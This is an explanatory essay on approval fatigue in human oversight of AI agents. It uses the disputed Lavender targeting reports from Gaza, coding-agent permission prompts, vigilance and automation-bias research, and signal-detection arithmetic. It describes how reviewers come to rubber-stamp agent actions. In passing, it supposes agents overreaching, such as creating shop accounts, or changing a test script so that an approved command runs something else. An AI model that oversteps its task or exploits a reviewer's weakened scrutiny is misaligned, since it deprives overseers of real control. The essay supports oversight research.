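# Approval fatigue in human oversight of AI agents

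## The Lavender case and how AI agents ask for permission

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or clicking in a browser. A mistaken action can delete data or spend money, so many agents stop before certain actions and show the user a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or deny one proposed action. Developers also employ staff to review agents' work. An automated system called a monitor scores or flags agent actions and picks out some cases, and staff examine a small share of those cases.

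Both arrangements depend on the person examining what they approve. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person handles many approval requests, whether from tiredness, habit or learned trust. It can end in rubber-stamping, which is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. Speed alone does not make an approval a rubber stamp. A programmer who approves a harmless one-line command after reading it for two seconds might well have noticed if it were harmful. An hour-long review can still be a rubber stamp if the reviewer spends it on evidence that would not reveal a problem.

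An extreme example of the problem comes from the war in Gaza, where officers signed off on the output of a system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputes much of this account.

### What the officers reported

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets. The magazine withheld their names. The most relevant testimony here comes from a senior officer identified as B.

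According to these officers, Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The army trained the software on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to recognize features they shared, then ran it on the rest of the population. Almost every resident received a rating from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes ratings of people by their suspected affiliation with armed groups. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but lists features that a system of this kind could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

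Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. B. said this was the peak and that the number kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The officers said the army approved sweeping use of its lists because of that result. From then on, officers had to treat a Lavender match much like an order, with no requirement to ask why the software had marked a person or to examine the raw intelligence behind the rating.

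One check remained for alleged junior militants. The officer confirmed that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and did dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Even in his account, an examination of the expected harm to civilians still had to follow before a strike. The investigation takes the 20-second figure from B. alone, though a follow-up article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to officers in the plural.

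### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. Their spokesperson told +972 and Local Call that the IDF do not use AI to incriminate targets, that the tools merely assist officers, and that no such kill list exists. The IDF also told *The Guardian* that they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack."

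The fullest statement is a page on data technologies that the IDF (2024) last updated in October 2026. It sets out a chain of human decisions:

- A trained intelligence analyst examines the available sources independently and identifies the target. A person's presence in the Lavender database cannot be the sole basis for this.
- An authorized intelligence officer approves the identification.
- Officers from other professions add their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm of that particular strike.

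The IDF also say the tools make errors less likely. In a statement the NZ Herald published, they said the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor showed *NAZA*, a documentary with testimony from 24 anonymous military insiders. The IDF replied that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", and that the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages and were guessing about the rest (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). The film adds witnesses, but it is weak as separate confirmation because it builds on the 2023–2025 reporting by +972, Local Call and *The Guardian* (Bahr, 2026, *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*), and Abraham worked on both.

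The objection about early stages is partly right, because intelligence officers are poorly placed to know what a commander weighs hours later. But the weak check B. describes happens at the intelligence stage, where someone decides whether a person is a militant. The later stages, as the IDF describes them, cover whether, how and when to strike. If the intelligence stage misidentifies someone, the commander will receive that identification as fact unless somebody rechecks it.

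The two sides disagree partly because the IDF mostly describe what their directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts can be true if a directive requires an independent examination and an officer under pressure completes it in 20 seconds. But the accounts contradict each other on two points. The officers say the army dropped the requirement to examine the evidence, whereas the IDF say the regulations in force require it. They also conflict on whether the military scores people at all. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and choose a threshold. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that they try to predict who is a terrorist, although the quoted passages don't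 name Lavender. The speaker also insisted that people make the decisions.

The military acknowledges using AI to help identify targets and says a human makes the final decision, according to AP's *An Israeli documentary on the war in Gaza sets off a firestorm* (2026). +972's follow-up article also states that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. Both sides agree that a person gave the final approval, but they disagree about what that person did beforehand.

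### Four conditions and some arithmetic

If the officers' account is right, the approval became a formality because there were many cases, there was little time for each, the machine was usually right, and the check was too shallow to find its errors.

The volume of targets came from a change of policy. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army struck only a few dozen people in their homes, all senior commanders, and an officer could cross-check the evidence for each at length. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army made every member of the group's military wing a target regardless of rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands. Superiors kept asking for more, and B. recalled them shouting, "Bring us more targets." Throughput pressure, the pressure to decide quickly because of deadlines, volume or quotas, makes a careful reviewer look like a bottleneck. The commander of Unit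 8200 used that word for human staff in his book. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on the list. These figures only illustrate scale. Nobody has reported that officers reviewed all 37,000 names or that the army attacked everyone on the list.

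Even as an illustration, the figure of 3,700 is uncertain. The officers put the sample at "several hundred". If it was 300, sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87 to 93 percent, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names on a list of 37,000. The staff also measured accuracy at only one time and, presumably, at one threshold. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that under broader definitions the software started to bring up civil defense staff and police officers. A lower threshold lets in people who resemble known militants less, so the error rate among them was probably higher than the one the staff had measured.

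B. said that officers at first checked the machine's output for mistakes, but cut this back to the male-or-female check once they saw that it was getting most cases right. An officer who approves everything on such a list is correct nine times out of ten. Another of the six defended the practice, saying that a suspected senior commander justified an officer's time, but that for a junior militant he would accept the machine's margin of error. This is a coherent way to ration officers' hours, but the people the machine had wrongly marked, and their families, bore the consequences.

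How much a check achieves depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are in fact dangerous or unwanted, here the share of wrong names. The catch rate is the share of those that the reviewer stops. With N cases, a base rate b and a catch rate c, the number of bad cases that go through is

N × b × (1 − c).

The check that B. describes caught none of the men whom Lavender marked in error, because it tested only whether the target was male. A policeman or a militant's cousin would pass, just as a militant would. So would a brother or son to whom a militant had given his phone, a mistake that B. called common. Spending two minutes on the check instead of 20 seconds would have changed nothing. The shortage of time explains why the army settled for this test, but the test failed because of what the officers looked at.

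Another criticism concerns the combined effect of the decisions. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve thousands of targets, each within seconds, a signature on each strike reveals very little about who dies or on what scale. Both the laws of war and the IDF's procedures, which the IDF presents as a safeguard, treat each attack separately. In Ben Daniel's view, a reviewer can therefore find every strike acceptable without ever considering whether all of them together are. The same is true of any system of case-by-case approval, including the much more ordinary one in which a programmer approves an AI agent's actions.

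### One session with a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a function that prints dates in the wrong format. The agent reads the relevant files, changes a few lines, and then proposes to run the project's tests to check whether the change works.

In Manual mode, the setting in which the user answers the prompts, the agent now stops. Anthropic gives an example of what appears on the screen. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that carries out typed commands) stand a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a note that it requires approval. The developer then has four choices:

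- **Yes** allows this command once.
- **Yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`** also allows later commands of the same form. The asterisk stands for whatever follows the first two words.
- **Yes, and switch to auto mode** passes later decisions to a classifier, an automated reviewer that takes the user's place.
- **No** stops the command from running.

The developer picks the first option. The tests run, two of them fail, and the output goes back to the agent. The agent edits the file and proposes `npm test` again, so the developer sees the same prompt as a minute ago. A small repair may take several such rounds. The "don't ask again" option would have prevented the later prompts. That saves the developer's attention, but it also means that one decision covers commands nobody has seen yet.

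The session can continue after a denial. The agent can suggest another command or explain why it wanted this one, and the user can give it new instructions. Refusing is therefore fairly easy for a user who has a reason to, but finding that reason is harder.

The developer needs to know more than the prompt displays. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". If the agent changed that entry earlier in the session, the same command runs a different script. Reading the command can reveal some dangers, such as an instruction to delete a folder, but not those inside the script. To rule those out, the developer has to open the configuration file and perhaps the test files too, which takes minutes for a command that is almost always harmless.

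Settings largely determine how often a developer sees such a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes rules that an organization can write once and distribute to all its developers. A rule can approve certain tools in advance or block them, and blocking rules apply in every mode, even the one that otherwise bypasses permission checks. Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI, combines a sandbox with an approval policy. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Under the "untrusted" policy, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go beyond it, and under "never", it does not stop for approval at all. The same repair might therefore produce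 a dozen prompts or none. A company that configures a coding agent, like an army that expands its target list, decides in advance how many cases a reviewer will face.

### Purchases and messages

An agent that operates a browser or a whole computer raises a different difficulty, because its basic action is a click or a keystroke, and the same click can open a menu on one page and spend $400 on another. Asking for approval before every click would make the agent useless, so a sensible design lets it navigate freely and asks only before a step with consequences.

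A user might ask such an agent to reorder printer ink. The agent finds a shop, searches for the cartridge, puts it in the basket and fills in the address. Before placing the order, it pauses and shows the item, the seller, the total price, the delivery address and the card it will charge. The user can confirm, correct something or cancel. Similarly, just before sending a message, the agent pauses and shows the recipients and the full text.

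Such a prompt can be easier to judge than a line of code, since most people can tell whether a price is too high or an email has the wrong addressee. But the user sees only the cartridge the agent chose, not the cheaper one it passed over, and an order summary is useful only if it matches what the shop will charge. The agent may also have gone beyond what the user asked for, which is called overreach, by creating an account with the shop or accepting its marketing terms, for example, and a prompt at the checkout comes too late to prevent that.

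### Before, during and after the action

Permission prompts are one of three ways in which a person can oversee an agent, and the differences lie mainly in timing.

If an agent must ask for approval first, the action doesn't happen until the person answers, so a correct refusal prevents the harm completely. But the agent has to wait, and the person must judge the action from its description, before any result exists.

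In live monitoring, the agent works while a person watches and can interrupt. The developer in the example might let Claude Code run without permission prompts, follow the commands as they scroll past, and halt the session when something looks wrong. This helps catch mistakes that build up over many steps, because the observer sees the direction of the work rather than one command at a time. Stopping the agent does not undo steps it has already run. The observer also has to keep up, which is difficult when agents can act faster than people read.

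A later audit works from records, such as the logs Codex can export of users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. At OpenAI, when security software on a computer flags unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent uses these logs to reconstruct what the user asked for and what Codex did. An auditor has time, context and knowledge of the outcome, which someone facing an approval prompt lacks. But any harm has already occurred by then, so the audit helps with future cases, by leading people to tighten a rule, fix a setting or revoke an agent's access.

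In practice these forms depend on each other, as the Lavender reporting shows. The hand check of several hundred names was an audit, and according to the officers, the army used its result to justify weakening the approval of every later name. It is reasonable to use an audit to decide how much approval is necessary, and software companies can do the same with their logs. This goes wrong when conditions change after the audit, as with the lowered thresholds, or when the error rate it found was too high to accept. According to Ben Kimon, the IDF say that they also assess the aftermath of strikes and have reviewed hundreds of incidents. Such reviews may improve later decisions, but they come too late to prevent deaths in the strikes they examine.

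### Where the comparison fails

The four conditions from the Lavender case also apply to AI agents. But the two cases differ in many other ways, and someone who treats a click on "Yes" as a small version of approving an air strike will draw the wrong conclusions.

The most obvious difference is the stakes. A wrong approval in Gaza could kill a person and their family, while a wrong approval of `npm test` usually wastes a few minutes. Some agents have access to customer databases, payment systems or live infrastructure, where a wrong approval could do serious damage, but the prompts that carry this risk are mixed in with many trivial ones. Approving most prompts quickly is therefore defensible in a way that B.'s 20 seconds were not.

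Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. Programmers can restore earlier versions of their files, and a shop may take back an unopened cartridge. Other actions can't be undone, such as deleting a database that has no backup, sending a confidential email to the wrong person, or publishing a password on the open internet. Prompts for irreversible actions therefore deserve far more of a reviewer's attention than prompts for edits. Lavender's reviewers could not prioritize in this way, because no mistaken strike could be undone.

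Reviewers have more reason to check carefully when they would bear the harm of a mistake themselves. The people whom Lavender misidentified had no part in the decision and could not object to it. A developer who lets an agent wreck a project usually bears the loss, which is a good reason to read the permission prompt. That incentive weakens when the developer works for a company with customers or the agent sends messages to strangers, because other people may then be harmed.

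The developer is also both user and overseer. The IDF describes these roles as separate, since the officers who identify targets do not decide on strikes. The developer at the permission prompt has set the task and wants it finished, so each refusal delays their own work. But the developer also knows best what they asked for, whereas B. had no comparable knowledge of the men on his list. A developer can therefore recognize overreach that an outside reviewer, who sees only a valid command, would let pass.

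Finally, the error rates differ, and a more reliable agent gives its reviewer less practice at saying no. By the officers' account, about one in ten of Lavender's names was wrong. An officer who reviewed 50 names a day would have had about five errors in front of him daily, and with a better test he could have found them and learned what they looked like. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one agent action in a thousand is dangerous, which would make the agent a hundred times more reliable than Lavender. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would then meet a dangerous one about every 20 working days, after nearly a thousand harmless ones.

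## Why reviewers miss errors that are rare

A developer who has approved nearly a thousand harmless prompts may approve a dangerous one for several reasons. They may have watched the screen too long to stay alert, or seen the same approval box so often that they no longer read it. They may have stopped expecting problems, or they may trust the agent and assume it is right. People call all of these fatigue, but rest helps with only some of them.

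Psychologists distinguish four relevant processes. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection the longer a person watches for something infrequent. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, such as a dialog box. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Automation bias is deference to a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. These processes often occur together, but the remedies an employer would probably try first would be expected to affect each one differently.

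| Process | What drives it | Breaks | Training | Fewer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching | Should help | Should help if the task can become automatic | Should help if the pace slows |
| Habituation | Repetition of a similar-looking prompt | Should help in part | Should help little | Should help, unless other notifications look the same |
| Low-prevalence effect | Rarity of dangerous cases | Should not help | Should help only if it changes what people expect to find | Should help if only harmless prompts disappear |
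| Automation bias | Trust in the machine, competing work | Should not help | Should help little | Should help only by freeing attention |

### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on British patrol aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch, even though they were extensively trained and had every reason to do well. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why in 1943. He imitated the radar screen with a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report (Hemmerich, Luna et al., *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, the double jump happened about 12 times per half-hour in a two-hour shift. At one step a second, that is roughly one step in 150.

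*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other tasks, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants who monitored a display for rare targets missed 40 percent in the first block of trials and 76 percent in the last. When targets were frequent, the miss rate settled at about 17 percent. Each block in the rare condition contained only two targets, so the upward trend is more reliable than the 40 and 76 percent figures themselves.

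Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, *The vigilance decrement*, 2025). In an experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several hundred practice trials made the task automatic, and performance then no longer declined during the watch. But automatic detection presumably requires a signal that always looks the same, and dangerous commands vary.

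These findings apply most directly to live monitoring. A developer can't overlook a permission prompt the way an operator overlooks a blip, because the agent waits for an answer. A developer who answers 50 prompts over a working day is also hardly keeping watch, so the findings probably don't explain why that developer fails to notice that one is dangerous.

### The same box again

Habituation begins quickly. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reproduces the abstract of a brain-scanning study in which the response to security warnings in visual processing areas dropped dramatically at the second exposure. A night away from the screen restores part of the response, but attention still declined over a working week in a later scanner study by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*.

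A weaker brain response does not prove that people decide worse, because a familiar picture takes less effort to recognize. In *Tuning out security warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured behavior in a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. Users heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks went by. Adherence fell much more slowly among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and it was still high at the end. This result is hard to explain by tiredness or by the rarity of danger, because a new appearance changes neither. However, much of this research comes from one group at Brigham Young University, so it has less independent support than the work on vigilance.

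Reducing the number of permission prompts may not be enough to prevent habituation. *The Fog of Warnings* presents three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell them apart. A developer who dismisses update notices all day may therefore respond weakly to a similar-looking permission prompt, even if the agent rarely shows one. Explaining the difference may not help, because the carry-over does not depend on a conscious decision.

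A coding agent's permission prompts look the same each time, but the command inside them varies. Getting used to how the prompt looks does no harm as long as the developer still reads the command. The danger is that the developer comes to notice only that a permission prompt has appeared.

### Trust in the machine

Even a reviewer who reads every word may trust an action too much because a machine proposed it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called ironies of automation. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when it fails, but doing the routine work kept the operator's skills and knowledge of the situation up to date. As the system becomes more capable, the operator becomes less prepared to intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to AI agents. Their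 position paper relies partly on developers' own reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The effect Bainbridge described is plausible for agents, but its size is uncertain.

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied the related problem of complacency, or checking a system too little when it usually works. Participants performed several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. People monitored well regardless of the system's reliability when watching the gauges was their only task.

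In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. Approving an agent's bad proposal is an error of commission. Novices and experts were both susceptible to automation bias, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that this happens because people with other things to do shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to handle well.

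A developer overseeing an agent may be poorly placed to catch rare errors. The agent usually works, its reliability looks constant from day to day, and the developer has other work to do while it runs. Taking a break doesn't change these conditions. Fewer prompts would help only if the developer used the time saved to examine the remaining ones.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect can occur without a long watch, repeated warnings or advice from a machine. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Observers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The researchers suggested that people who repeatedly and correctly answer "no target" end each search a little sooner, until they stop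 before they would have found a target.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reproduced the effect and then appeared to eliminate it by letting people correct their answers. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothing and fruit, in 1,400 trials each. Ten of them missed 10 percent of the tools when tools appeared in half of the trials and 31 percent when they appeared in 2 percent. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their final miss rates were 4 and 10 percent. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had pressed "absent" too soon out of habit.

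Fleck and Mitroff's result is less decisive than their paper's title suggests. Misses more than doubled, from 4 to 10 percent, but the group had only ten people and the rise was not statistically significant. Hasty key presses also can't explain errors by radiologists, who, as Fleck and Mitroff point out, spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They cite a large radiological study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later found an effect in breast-cancer screening. Readers missed 30 percent of cancers in the clinic, but only 12 percent of the same cancers when cancers were common, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not account for the whole difference.

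A short delay between approving a permission prompt and running the command would let a developer take back a slip of the finger, but it wouldn't help one who failed to see the danger.

Another explanation is that people's minds wander when nothing turns up. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of trials for one group and 50 percent for the other, and after a quarter of the trials the participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10 percent group. The researchers do not claim that it explains the whole effect. They relied on participants' reports of mind wandering and did not manipulate it, so cause and effect remain uncertain. If mind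 wandering is the main cause, breaks might reduce the low-prevalence effect more than the usual account implies.

Attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several: showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Wolfe's group tested seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, a form of planted test case, improved detection (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to answer "yes", whether or not they also became better at seeing targets.

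### Separating eyesight from judgment

In signal detection theory, a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart is separate from their readiness to raise an alarm. Suppose every proposed action arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Dangerous actions arouse more on average, but a harmless command can look worse than a well-disguised dangerous one. The harmless and dangerous actions therefore form two overlapping bell curves when plotted by how much suspicion they arouse.

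Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds apart, and at 3 the curves overlap only a little. The decision criterion is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer refuses. With a stricter criterion, the reviewer needs more evidence of danger to refuse, which produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Experience or a clearer display can raise d′. The criterion depends on what the reviewer expects and on how serious the consequences of each kind of mistake are.

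The best criterion follows from comparing expected costs. Refusal is the better choice when the probability that the action is dangerous, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, times the cost of a false alarm. With a base rate b, this means refusing whenever the evidence is more than R times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one, where

R = (1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

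If the two curves have the same width, the resulting miss rate is

Φ(ln R / d′ − d′/2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table applies this to a reviewer whose d′ is always 3 and for whom both mistakes cost the same.

| Base rate | R | Miss rate | Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
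| 50% | 1 | 7% | 5,000 | 334 | 334 |
| 10% | 9 | 22% | 1,000 | 221 | 115 |
| 1% | 99 | 51% | 100 | 51 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 79% | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The miss rate rises from about 7 percent in the first row to about 51 percent in the third, although the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones just as well as before. The reviewer is not being careless, because the strict criterion reduces the total number of mistakes. At a base rate of 1 percent, it leads to 63 mistakes per 10,000 actions. The old criterion would have led to about 668, nearly all of them refusals of harmless actions.

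This policy is sensible because misses and false alarms were assumed to be equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, R at a base rate of 1 percent returns to 1 and the miss rate to 7 percent. The reviewer then catches 93 of the 100 dangerous actions but refuses about 660 harmless ones, or about seven for every dangerous action caught. A company that wants this result has to accept the interruptions. A developer at a prompt may not accept them, because a false alarm delays their work immediately, while a miss may do no harm until much later.

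*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a criterion 1.80 standard deviations stricter, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was about as large in professionals as in novices. Its exact size is doubtful, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The direction is better supported, because the largest and most precise studies also found a shift toward a stricter criterion, though a smaller one.

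Differences in feedback make these findings harder to apply to AI agents. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. In some tasks where people judge items one at a time without feedback, the shift reverses, and people start to count milder cases as bad when bad cases become rare. Caruso and colleagues found few direct tests of this in visual search. A developer answering permission prompts gets partial feedback. Nothing visibly goes wrong after most approvals, which feels like confirmation, but some harmful actions also have no visible result.

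The theory allows two explanations for the decline in detection among Mackworth's observers. If time on watch lowers sensitivity (d′), tired people see the signal less well and need rest. If it only makes their criterion stricter, they still see the signal, and changing what they expect or the consequences of a miss could restore detection. Klein and Feltmate trace this dispute to 1963, when two research teams reached opposite conclusions. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Critics later replied that many of these losses could be artifacts. When observers already raise almost no false alarms, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but don't think it justifies concluding that sensitivity never declines.

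Reviewers can also miss errors that are common. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of an agent's requests were unsafe, and people with a plain prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe ones.

### Whether a more accurate agent does less harm

When an agent makes fewer mistakes, its reviewer has reason to be less suspicious and so catches a smaller share of them, which is a version of Bainbridge's irony. In the table, the catch rate drops from 78 to 21 percent as the base rate of mistakes falls from 10 to 0.1 percent.

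Total harm still falls, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. The number of dangerous actions that the reviewer approves drops from 221 per 10,000 to 8. If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, more harm can get through only if the reviewer's miss rate rises more than tenfold, which is possible only if the reviewer used to miss less than 10 percent. Wolfe's searchers also missed fewer targets in total when targets were rarer. Their miss rates imply 350 missed targets per 10,000 images when half of the images contained one, and 30 when 1 percent did.

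Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied players of a game who had to look for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). At frequencies of exactly 1 percent and 0.15 percent, players would miss the common item 8 times in 10,000 searches and the rare one 11 times. The common items actually appeared more often than that and the rare ones less often, so the real comparison is more favorable to rare items, and the items may also have differed in difficulty. Still, reviewers can apparently miss such a large share of rare errors that much of the benefit of having fewer errors is lost.

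The benefit can also disappear if people give a better agent more work. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and a company responds by letting it take ten times as many actions. The number of dangerous actions stays at 100, but the reviewer in the table now approves 79 of them instead of 51.

Without such growth, the improvement comes almost entirely from the agent. The reviewer stops 49 dangerous actions per 10,000 at a base rate of 1 percent, but only 2 at 0.1 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a catch rate measured in a test where half of the cases are dangerous will hold at work. The reviewer in the table would catch 93 percent of dangerous actions in such a test. That rate predicts 7 approved dangerous actions per 10,000 at a base rate of 1 percent, when the real number would be 51.

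## What people do as approval requests pile up

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 percent in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97 percent in August. On these figures, the refusal rate fell by more than half in five months. This is weak evidence that people became less careful, because Anthropic does not say which users or weeks the figures cover, and the mix of prompts probably changed in between. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, and some users no longer saw prompts because they had switched them off or let the classifier decide.

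Anthropic argues that a 97 percent approval rate suggests many users click through "reflexively", although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company had a reason to stress the weakness of manual approval, because it was announcing that the classifier would become the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of single permission requests, so they don't simply approve whatever the agent shows them. A plan gives them more to object to, so the difference in rates doesn't show how much more carefully they read plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Someone who rejects a plan may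 just prefer another approach, whereas a single command usually belongs to the work the user has already left to the agent. Commands are also far more numerous, since one instruction sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100.

### What an approval rate can show

If 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 percent of requests, and so does a reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 3 percent at random. The table shows three reviewers who each answer 10,000 requests, of which 300 are dangerous.

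| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 300 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Spots half of the dangerous requests | 150 | 150 | 97% | 50% |
| Refuses at random | 9 | 291 | 97% | 3% |

An approval rate does put a ceiling on the catch rate when the base rate is high enough. A reviewer with approval rate A refuses a share 1 − A of all requests. Even if every one of those refusals stops a dangerous action, the catch rate cannot exceed

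(1 − A) / b,

where b is the base rate. If 10 percent of requests were dangerous, someone who approves 97 percent would catch at most 30 percent of them. The officers' account of Lavender describes roughly this situation, so an officer who approved almost every name must have missed almost every error. At a base rate of 3 percent or less, the ceiling is 100 percent and the approval rate reveals nothing about negligence.

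Anthropic has not published the share of Claude Code's prompts that are dangerous. Its study of how people use its models as agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built. Those were not Claude Code prompts, and a reversible action can still be unwanted. But if the share of dangerous requests is anywhere near 1 percent, a perfect reviewer would approve about 99 percent, and a user who approves only 97 percent would be refusing more harmless requests than dangerous ones.

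Researchers can measure whether people catch dangerous requests only if they know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic planted one dangerous request in front of each of 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved it.

### Rules that remove the prompt

The approval rate also leaves out commands that no longer produce a prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

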